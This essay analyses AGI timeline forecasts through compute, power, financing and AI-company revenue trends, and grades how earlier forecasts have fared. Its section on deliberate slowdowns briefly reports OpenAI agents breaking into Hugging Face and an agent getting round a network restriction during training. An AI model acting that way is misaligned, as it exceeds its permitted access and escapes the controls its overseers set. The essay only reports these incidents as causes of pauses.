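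Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If the two companies started with a combined 20 per cent and both grew at OpenAI's rate while the world's compute kept tripling each year, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five.

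Chip factories have less room to grow. TSMC in Taiwan makes all the leading AI chips, and 80,000 Hours estimates that they already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. Once that share doubles, TSMC would have to build new factories to make more. Those factories would need lithography machines to print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. 80,000 Hours thinks that even if ASML made as many machines as it could, world chip production might grow by only 20 per cent a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, compute would then grow by about 50 per cent a year.

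Chip sales show no sign of this slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Memory chips are scarce, but TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that new production should ease shortages of memory and AI chips by late 2027 or early 2028.

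### Power

The insurance broker Howden found that data centres' demand for power has grown by 19 per cent a year since 2000 and the US grid by 2 per cent, figures that TechRadar and *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) both report. TechRadar's headline misreads these growth rates as showing that demand is ten times supply. Data centres' share of the grid was 5 per cent in 2025, and at those rates it would reach only about 11 per cent in 2030. But an average since 2000 is a poor guide to AI, which is growing much faster. 80,000 Hours calculates that AI chips will use at least 4 per cent of US electricity by 2028 if they keep selling at the current rate, and that another tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40 per cent or more.

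The International Energy Agency expects much slower growth than that. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the agency counts 120 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds today and expects another 120 by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it (90 gigawatts) for AI. At Anthropic's ratio of about 850 H100e per megawatt, the world's AI chips drew about 19 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If compute triples in 2026 and chips do a third more work per watt each year, AI will draw about 42 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Adding 90 gigawatts to that by the end of 2030 would, on this rough calculation, let compute grow about 1.8-fold a year. That is close to the 1.5-fold growth that ASML's machines might allow, although the agency is forecasting what companies will build, and they could build more.

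In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it. This makes the limit look easier to overcome, but not quickly. The International Energy Agency says that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to build and that transmission lines can take three to five times longer. Companies are therefore installing gas turbines on site, and Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on them, but turbines are scarce too. The Week's *Data centers* describes an Oracle project in New Mexico that ran into trouble after regulators blocked its gas pipeline. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies may complete only half of planned data-centre capacity in the near term.

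### Finance

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, because investors lent nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of the money lent, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. A separate company borrows the money for the chips, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders.

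The terms suggest that lenders trusted Anthropic's suppliers more than Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits from selling these chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent on most of that debt and 8.5 per cent on the other $4.5 billion of chip debt, which Broadcom did not back and which is repaid last.

Broadcom and its partners hope to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. On the same terms, Broadcom's maximum loss would grow from $29 billion to as much as $580 billion. Lenders might need less protection by then because Anthropic's revenue has grown so much, but the first deal doesn't show that lenders would accept a programme twenty times larger.

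The growth in spending needed after 2027 would be much harder to sustain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects capital spending of over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading companies can no longer gain share, fourfold growth in their compute would require total AI spending to more than double every year. Even doubling every year would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

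### The argument that AGI comes by about 2030 or much later

Based on these limits, 80,000 Hours argues that compute and research staff, which are growing unusually fast, will probably both grow more slowly starting sometime between 2028 and 2032. It argues that AGI is most likely to arrive while they are growing fastest. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time they slow, its chance of arriving in any given year falls, unless AI has become good enough to keep progress going by itself.

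The table shows how this works for several gaps between the largest training run of 2026 and AGI. Compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2029 and 1.5-fold a year after that. Algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year throughout, except in the last column, where it slows after 2029 in the same proportion as compute.

| Gap in effective compute | No slowdown | Compute slows | Both slow |
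|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | Mid-2029 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2029 |
| Ten-thousandfold | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2030 | Summer 2031 |
| A millionfold | Early 2032 | Autumn 2033 | Spring 2038 |
| A hundred-millionfold | Autumn 2033 | Late 2036 | Early 2045 |

"Much later" is therefore right only if AGI is still far off when growth slows and algorithmic progress also slows. If AGI is nearly within reach in 2030, the slowdown delays it by about a year. 80,000 Hours also allows for this, very roughly giving a 40 per cent chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30 per cent to a middle case before 2036, and 30 per cent to everything else. It warns that these figures could easily shift by 25 percentage points.

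The physical limits arguably depend on how much people are willing to pay. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the past five years, which is little compared with the trillions that AI might earn. More spending would probably loosen the limits eventually, but growth could still slow in the meantime, because ASML's suppliers and the builders of power lines need years to expand however much they are paid.

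Epoch AI argues that compute would keep growing even if growth in spending slowed. Suppose the world's AI compute has just tripled in a year and spending then stays flat, while chips deliver 30 per cent more compute per dollar each year. If no chips are retired, compute still grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Companies can keep training new models on the chips they already have.

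### Where revenue growth comes from

An AI company's revenue can be split into three parts:

revenue = compute × share of compute that serves customers × revenue per unit of that compute

The limits above constrain growth in compute. The share of compute that serves customers is also limited. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. Using all of it for customers would double revenue only once and would end the company's research. Revenue per unit of compute is the only part with no obvious ceiling.

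Kokotajlo used this reasoning against Larsen's extrapolation. He argued that Anthropic's compute would only about triple in each of the following years, so revenue per FLOP would also have to roughly triple each year for revenue to grow tenfold. Anthropic had previously been able to devote more of its compute to customers, but he thought that couldn't continue for long. Anthropic then tripled its revenue in the first three months of 2026. When a reader pointed out that his argument had made this look unlikely, Kokotajlo admitted he was surprised but stood by it.

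Both reactions are reasonable. His breakdown shows what tenfold revenue growth would require, but it doesn't rule that growth out. In 2025, most of Anthropic's revenue growth came from more compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's compute at 209,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and about 1.19 million a year later, 5.7 times as much. Its revenue run rate grew ninefold, so revenue per H100 equivalent rose only about 1.6-fold. The compute estimates are uncertain enough that compute could explain anything from half of the growth to all of it.

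In early 2026 the balance changed, as Anthropic's spending on compute shows:

| Period | Compute cost per dollar of revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.51 | $0.66 |
| January–March 2026 | $0.71 | $1.41 |
| April–June 2026 (projected) | $0.56 | $1.79 |
| July–September 2026 | about $0.59 | about $1.70 |

The first row uses Epoch AI's figures of $6.8 billion spent on cloud computing and $4.5 billion earned. The next two rows come from Quartz (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. The last row compares booked revenue with Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. The sources may not define compute costs in the same way.

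Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute more than doubled between 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and rose again in the second quarter. By the third quarter it had stopped rising, and revenue grew only because Anthropic bought more compute, which is the constraint Kokotajlo described. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. For revenue to grow tenfold in a year, each dollar of compute would have to bring in 2.5 times as much by the end of that year, or about $4.25.

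That is possible, because compute used for customers may already earn this much. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes a claim that Anthropic has earned up to $50 million per megawatt, while compute costs $10 to $15 million per megawatt. That is up to $3.30 to $5 for every dollar spent on compute. The claim isn't backed by accounts, but it fits the table if no more than about half of Anthropic's compute serves customers. Scarcity also helps raise revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of AI-generated tokens grows three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, and that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. But Anthropic rents its chips, so higher prices also raise its costs.

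### What a chip earns

In April 2025, Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent of compute, roughly the same as world output per person. The figure hadn't grown since ChatGPT appeared, although models had become far more capable. He took this as evidence that AI wasn't much more productive than an ordinary worker, and saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase until AI had automated the economy.

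Nobody seems to have published an updated figure, but we can estimate one for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The run rates come from You and Bye. For August 2026, we assume compute has grown three- to fourfold a year since the end of 2025.

| Date | Combined run rate | Compute (H100e) | Revenue per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6.5 billion | 0.6 million | $10,900 |
| End of 2025 | $30 billion | 2.9 million | $10,200 |
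| August 2026 | $105 billion | 6.1–7.4 million | $14,000–17,000 |

Erdil's figure held through 2025 and then rose by roughly 40 to 70 per cent in eight months. The rise is some evidence against his expectation, but it is far smaller than the dramatic increase he ruled out.

If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic keeps growing at a constant rate, it will reach Erdil's $20 trillion threshold in September 2029. If the world's AI compute triples every year until the end of 2028 and then grows by half each year, there will be about 590 million H100e by that date. With half of them, the two companies would have to earn about $68,000 per H100e, four to five times as much as in August 2026. AI that could do a skilled professional's job might well earn that. The physical limits therefore don't rule out the date, but meeting it would require AI to earn much more per chip, whereas earlier revenue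 growth came mostly from adding chips.

### Comparisons with earlier booms

Erdil's main historical comparison is with internet companies. Their combined revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. After the crash of 2000, growth slowed by a factor of ten, and inflation-adjusted revenue has doubled at most twice since. The internet changed a great deal of work in that time without coming close to replacing workers, which supports his view that a technology can grow explosively for a decade and then slow. But internet revenue had reached $800 billion before its growth slowed. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts all generative AI at nearly $200 billion a year, so AI could grow fourfold before reaching that size.

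Revenue growth at single companies has slowed much more abruptly. Zoom's annual accounts show that its revenue grew more than fourfold in the year to January 2021, when the pandemic moved meetings online, then by 55 per cent the next year and 7 per cent the year after. Moderna's Covid vaccine raised its revenue from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, a faster rise than Anthropic's in 2025 and from a larger base, but by 2023 its revenue had fallen below $7 billion. Fast growth at a large size is therefore not enough to show that a company's growth will follow a new pattern.

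Both companies met a sudden need with one product, and growth ended when most customers had it. Anthropic instead keeps releasing better models with new uses. You and Bye describe such growth as a series of S-shaped curves, one on top of another. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold to $1 billion a year in 2023, and then only threefold in 2024. Growth from coding agents could slow in the same way. Whether another curve follows depends on what the next models can do, which we can't predict from past revenue.

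The rarity of growth as fast as Anthropic's is some evidence that it will slow. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $787 million in the second quarter of 2025, so revenue a year later was almost 15 times as high. A forecaster who relied in 2024 on how young companies usually grow would have been badly wrong about both years since. Because such growth is so rare, there are also hardly any similar companies that show how it ends.

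### Slower sales or slower progress

If revenue growth falls, a forecaster has to work out why before changing the forecast date for AGI. Customers may have run out of new uses for models because the models have stopped improving, in which case AGI would be further away. But a company may also have too few chips to serve its customers, or it may have cut prices to keep customers or moved compute into research. None of these means that its models are improving more slowly, and moving compute into research could bring AGI closer.

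Prices help to show whether sales growth is slowing because a company lacks chips or because customers lack uses for them. The price of using chips should rise in a shortage, as customers compete for the available supply, and fall if chips stand idle. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, which suggests that demand was still ahead of supply. Anthropic's price cuts later in the year are harder to interpret, because either cheaper models or stronger competitors could explain them.

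Slow sales could still delay AGI by leaving companies less money for chips. Companies sign leases and building contracts years ahead, so weak sales in 2027 would mainly affect the compute available from about 2029.

A few months of slower growth are poor evidence that a trend is ending. Early in 2026, Epoch AI observed that Anthropic's revenue growth might already have slowed, from tenfold a year to sevenfold a year since July 2025. The company then tripled its revenue run rate in one quarter.

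### Whether researchers can keep finding improvements

Algorithmic progress isn't limited by factories or power lines, but each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. 80,000 Hours argues that a constant rate of progress therefore requires an exponentially growing research workforce. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and each doubling halves the percentage gain from the same research effort. If that effort then stopped growing, the next tripling would take 1.8 years and the one after that 5.5 years.

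Companies have so far avoided this by hiring. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, though many of them don't do research. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 300,000, and its competitors are hiring from the same pool. The number of machine-learning papers has doubled about every two years, so the pool is growing, but more slowly than OpenAI did. 80,000 Hours expects the workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade, and its growth to slow in the early 2030s. Growth in experiment compute would slow at about the same time, for the same reasons as growth in all compute.

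Some recent progress also came from a shift that can't be repeated. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. During that shift, companies could increase compute for reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute, but from now on the two will grow together. 80,000 Hours expects researchers to find something new to scale up, as they have every year or two. That record is encouraging but short, and researchers made those discoveries while staff and compute were growing quickly.

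AI agents could make up for a shortage of human researchers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. That pace can't last long, because it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, and agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Still, a shortage of people probably limits algorithmic progress less than a shortage of compute does.

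### Deliberate slowdowns

Trend-based forecasts usually assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. 80,000 Hours gives its probabilities assuming no major pause, and the AI Futures Project has made a similar assumption since August.

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both held back some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September an OpenAI agent got round a network restriction during training. Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training, testing and running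 of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The three trends reflect such decisions poorly. Chip orders continue during a pause, so compute spending looks the same. Shelving a release can reduce revenue even though the model exists. This may have contributed to OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November, but no published figures show how much.

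A short pause at one company delays its AGI by at most the length of the pause, and by less if the company keeps adding chips and ideas in the meantime. It delays the first AGI only if no competitor gets there sooner. A lasting limit on growth can delay AGI much longer. If AGI is 5.1 years away and a rule doubles the time each tenfold gain in effective compute takes, the wait becomes 10.2 years.

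Readers who want to know when AGI will arrive have to account for the chance of a slowdown themselves. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 35 per cent. The chance of a slowdown probably changes as AI improves. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that only capable agents could have caused, so companies and governments may be most likely to intervene as a trend approaches its threshold.

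## How well forecasts from each trend have done so far

Someone who forecasts AGI from a trend can misjudge how fast the trend will grow, or can get the growth right but overestimate how capable AI will be by then. Company accounts can show within a year or two whether revenue or chip sales matched a forecast. Checking whether a trend predicts capability takes longer, and nobody can yet score a predicted AGI date that is still in the future.

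### Early hardware forecasts

Moravec's forecast of strong AI by about 2010 is one of the few whose date has passed. The trend he relied on continued as he expected, but strong AI did not arrive by then. By 1999 he had already moved his forecast for machines with human intelligence to around 2040.

Kurzweil, who also extrapolated hardware, predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge couldn't tell it from a person in conversation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who was partly influenced by Kurzweil's projections, wrote in 2011 that the most likely year for human-level AGI was 2025 and the mean was 2028. The median of his distribution was about 2027, so he gave AGI a little under a 50% chance of arriving by now. Its absence is slight evidence against his forecast, and it is too early to judge Kurzweil's.

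### What biological anchors got wrong

Cotra's median of about 2050 is also in the future, but her inputs can already be checked. Scott Alexander checked them in his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, using a report card on Cotra's and Davidson's models that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data.

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Crox, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
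| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of compute. They underestimated the growth of training compute partly because they ignored the length of training runs, which companies have been increasing. Their error on algorithms was much larger. After five years, efficiency that triples each year is 65 times as high as efficiency that grows 1.3-fold each year.

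Alexander is broadly right to conclude that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to today's views, but he understates the error on compute. Cotra expected growth to slow after the mid-2020s, and her long-run assumptions imply that effective compute grows only 2.5-fold a year. Alexander puts the distance to AGI in her model at about twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how long it takes to cover that distance from 2020 when the long-run assumptions are corrected one at a time.

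| Correction | Growth in effective compute | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| Compute only | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms only | 5.8-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

The algorithmic correction brings the date forward by 14 years and the compute correction by 12. The compute correction assumes that training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year into the 2030s. If limits on chip production and power supply prevent that, Cotra's long-run figure for compute may prove more accurate than it looks now.

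Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She lengthened Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition to two or three years, because image recognition is a narrow task with a clear test that many researchers can work on directly, while nobody can yet optimise a transformative model that way. Without this adjustment, the first date in the table would be about 2044. Most of the error therefore came from Hernandez and Brown's result, which measured progress on a task that was easy to optimise for.

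Her model was also too confident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that it used single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices, when it should have used ranges. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have included rates like the one Crox reports, and would probably have raised the model's estimated chance of AGI before 2030 above 8 per cent.

Another criticism concerns Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph observed that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, it is unclear which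 year a forecaster should start counting algorithmic progress from. With threefold progress a year, moving the base year by five years changes the threshold by a factor of 243, equivalent to 2.3 years of growth at the corrected rate.

When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but current opinion is also a forecast, so the match doesn't show that the corrected model works. A reader of the review suspected that opinion had influenced Cotra's original date too, and that if she had found faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander doubted this because she had relied on almost the only study of algorithmic progress available.

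Effective compute has predicted capability fairly well so far. Alexander finds that the scaling laws have mostly held. He sees two breaks in the long-run trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, before Cotra wrote, and time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, when models started to use more compute while answering. Yudkowsky had expected a change of method too large to describe as a gain in efficiency, and Alexander thinks nothing on that scale had happened by early 2026. This record supports Cotra's choice to base her forecast on effective compute, but it doesn't show whether any of her thresholds is right.

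### Nvidia's sales since Erdil's forecast

In April 2025 Erdil compared linear, slowing and exponential paths for Nvidia's revenue and preferred the slowing one. The table reconstructs these paths as quarterly revenue, starting from the $35 billion that Verdict, a business news site, reported for the quarter ending in October 2024. The first doubling on the slowing path is assumed to take a year.

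| Quarter ending | Linear | Slowing | Exponential | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $55 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion | $57.0 billion |
| October 2026 | $75 billion | $114 billion | $140 billion | $115.8 billion |

After one year the linear path, which Erdil had called far too pessimistic, was the closest. After two years his preferred path was almost exactly right. But he had expected growth to slow, whereas Nvidia reported yearly growth of 62 per cent in October 2025 and 103 per cent a year later. Judging Erdil only by the latest figure would therefore give him too much credit, though judging him only by the change in the growth rate would give him too little.

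The next year should make it clearer which path Nvidia's revenue is following. Revenue would reach about $170 billion in the quarter to October 2027 on the slowing path and $235 billion if growth continued at the present rate. We won't be able to tell sooner from Nvidia's guidance, because the company beat its $108 billion forecast for the latest quarter by 7 per cent.

None of these figures tests whether revenue predicts the automation of remote work. Nvidia's annualised revenue is about 2 per cent of Erdil's $20 trillion threshold. If AI's share of remote work rose in proportion to Nvidia's revenue, AI would now be doing about 2 per cent of that work, but nobody measures the share accurately enough to check.

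### AI 2027's revenue path

*AI 2027* projects revenue for a fictional leading AI company, and this revenue can be compared with real companies' accounts. The projection started from OpenAI's revenue of about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024. Its supporters expected revenue to keep roughly tripling each year, though one conceded that there were only about two years of usable data.

Revenue forecasts for OpenAI have been very close so far, though they rest on thin evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares a prediction of $18 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025 with an actual figure of about $20 billion. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company then reaches $55 billion in 2026. If that figure is for the end of the year, steady growth from $18 billion would bring revenue to about $50 billion by the end of November, which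 matches OpenAI's reported revenue.

The same path did not match Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's run rate was about half the predicted $18 billion at the end of 2025, but by the end of October 2026 it was $81 billion, compared with about $46 billion on that path. The scenario is about whichever company leads, so it underestimated revenue, although someone who used it to forecast only OpenAI's revenue would call it accurate.

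Other forecasters also underestimated revenue. The AI Digest surveyed people on how AI would progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. According to the AI Futures Project, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies was about twice what respondents had forecast. The same people were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well AI fixes problems in real software. They expected the best score to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it was 81 per cent.

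### Grades for different measures in one scenario

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions in *AI 2027* and expressed most results as a pace. At 100 per cent, progress was as fast as predicted, and at 50 per cent it was half as fast.

| Measure | Outcome by the end of 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $20 billion, against $18 billion predicted | Ahead |
| Compute | Mostly as predicted, except perhaps the largest training run | About on pace |
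| Time horizon at 80% success | Depends on which of two predicted paths is used | 66% or 104% |
| Highest company valuation | $500 billion in October, against June in the scenario | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 74.5%, against 85% predicted from a start of 72% | 19% |
| AI's speed-up of software research | About what the project had originally assumed for early 2025 | 17% |

The SWE-bench pace is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain. The time horizon has two grades because the project published a graph that contained an error. Progress was slow compared with that graph but on schedule compared with a typical path from the underlying model.

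The 80 per cent pace that commentators often quote for revenue is an average of revenue and valuation. Valuation was at 44 per cent, so revenue alone must have been at about 116 per cent. Revenue moved further ahead in the following months, and project members said that valuations had roughly caught up.

The 17 per cent for uplift is also easy to misread. It understates how much uplift has grown, because the project lowered its estimate for early 2025 after publishing *AI 2027*. Suppose a forecaster predicts that uplift will rise from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, but later concludes that it started at 1.1 and has now reached 1.35. Measured from the original starting point, uplift has covered 17 per cent of the predicted rise. Measured from the revised one, it has risen by 0.25, or 83 per cent as much as predicted. The second figure is better for judging how fast AI is improving, and the first for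 working out how far AI is still behind the scenario.

### Why revenue was ahead of uplift

At the end of 2025, customers were paying more for AI than the scenario predicted, but AI was speeding up research less than predicted. Firms may have been finding new uses for existing models faster than the models were improving. If so, revenue would be a poor guide to when AI will automate research.

The uplift estimates may also have been too unreliable to show real progress. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Most other evidence came from people's impressions of their own speed. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that users of a single Anthropic model had reported gains of 30 to 700 per cent. Kokotajlo replied that the project badly wanted better estimates, and that METR's trial had come out after *AI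 2027*.

METR's later study of Anthropic makes the revenue figures look more informative, because it suggests that AI had about doubled the speed of algorithmic progress there by October 2026. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, so uplift, which had looked furthest behind, would be slightly ahead of the scenario. This depends heavily on METR's central estimate, though. If overall progress has sped up only 1.3-fold, which METR considers possible, AI has made algorithmic progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and uplift is still well behind.

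METR's result doesn't show that the February grade was wrong either, since uplift may have been low at the end of 2025 and then risen quickly as stronger models came into use. Still, someone who put more weight on revenue than on uplift in February 2026 would have been less surprised by METR's findings in November.

Revenue may have been an early warning here because of what Anthropic sells. The company attributes its growth partly to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Programmers outside Anthropic pay for much the same help that its own researchers use. Income from a chatbot or a video generator could grow just as fast without being evidence about AI research.

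### From a grade to a date

The project also uses its grades to adjust the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* reaches full coding automation around the beginning of 2027, 21 months after it appeared. At a given pace, the adjusted wait is:

months from April 2025 = 21 / pace

In February, averaging across categories put progress at 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging across individual predictions gave a higher mean of 75 per cent and median of 84 per cent, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Coding automation would arrive in April 2028 at 58 per cent and in May 2027 at 84 per cent, so the choice of average moves the date by almost a year. The forecasters preferred the lower figures because they care more about what AI can do with its compute than about how much compute there is. That preference is sensible, but it is the forecasters'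 judgement of their own work.

In August 2026 the project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. By then it had dropped the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025, and had split uplift into public and internal figures. Dropping old predictions keeps a grade current, but it also removed the weak SWE-bench result, so part of the increase may come from the change in which predictions were graded.

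### A short record

Few of these tests are independent. Cotra and Davidson made nearly the same assumption about algorithms, so Crox's report card mostly counts the same mistake twice. The revenue tests cover about two years of a boom, so they can't show how any of these methods would perform after investors lost confidence, which is when the slow and fast forecasts would differ most.

Forecasters also change their dates as evidence comes in, as they should, but this makes it harder to say who was right. *AI 2027* put the automation of coding in 2027, and Kokotajlo has since moved his date later, to late 2029, and then earlier again. If coding is automated at any time from 2027 to 2029, one of these forecasts will look good. A fair score would weight each forecast by how long its author held it.

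The November forecasts will be among the first about research automation that anyone can check soon, but one result will be weak evidence. If one forecaster gives SAR in 2027 a 70 per cent chance and another gives it 30 per cent, its arrival that year would favour the first by a factor of only 2.3. The forecast applies only if there is no major deliberate slowdown, so if SAR doesn't arrive, a long pause at a leading company could mean the forecast can't be scored.
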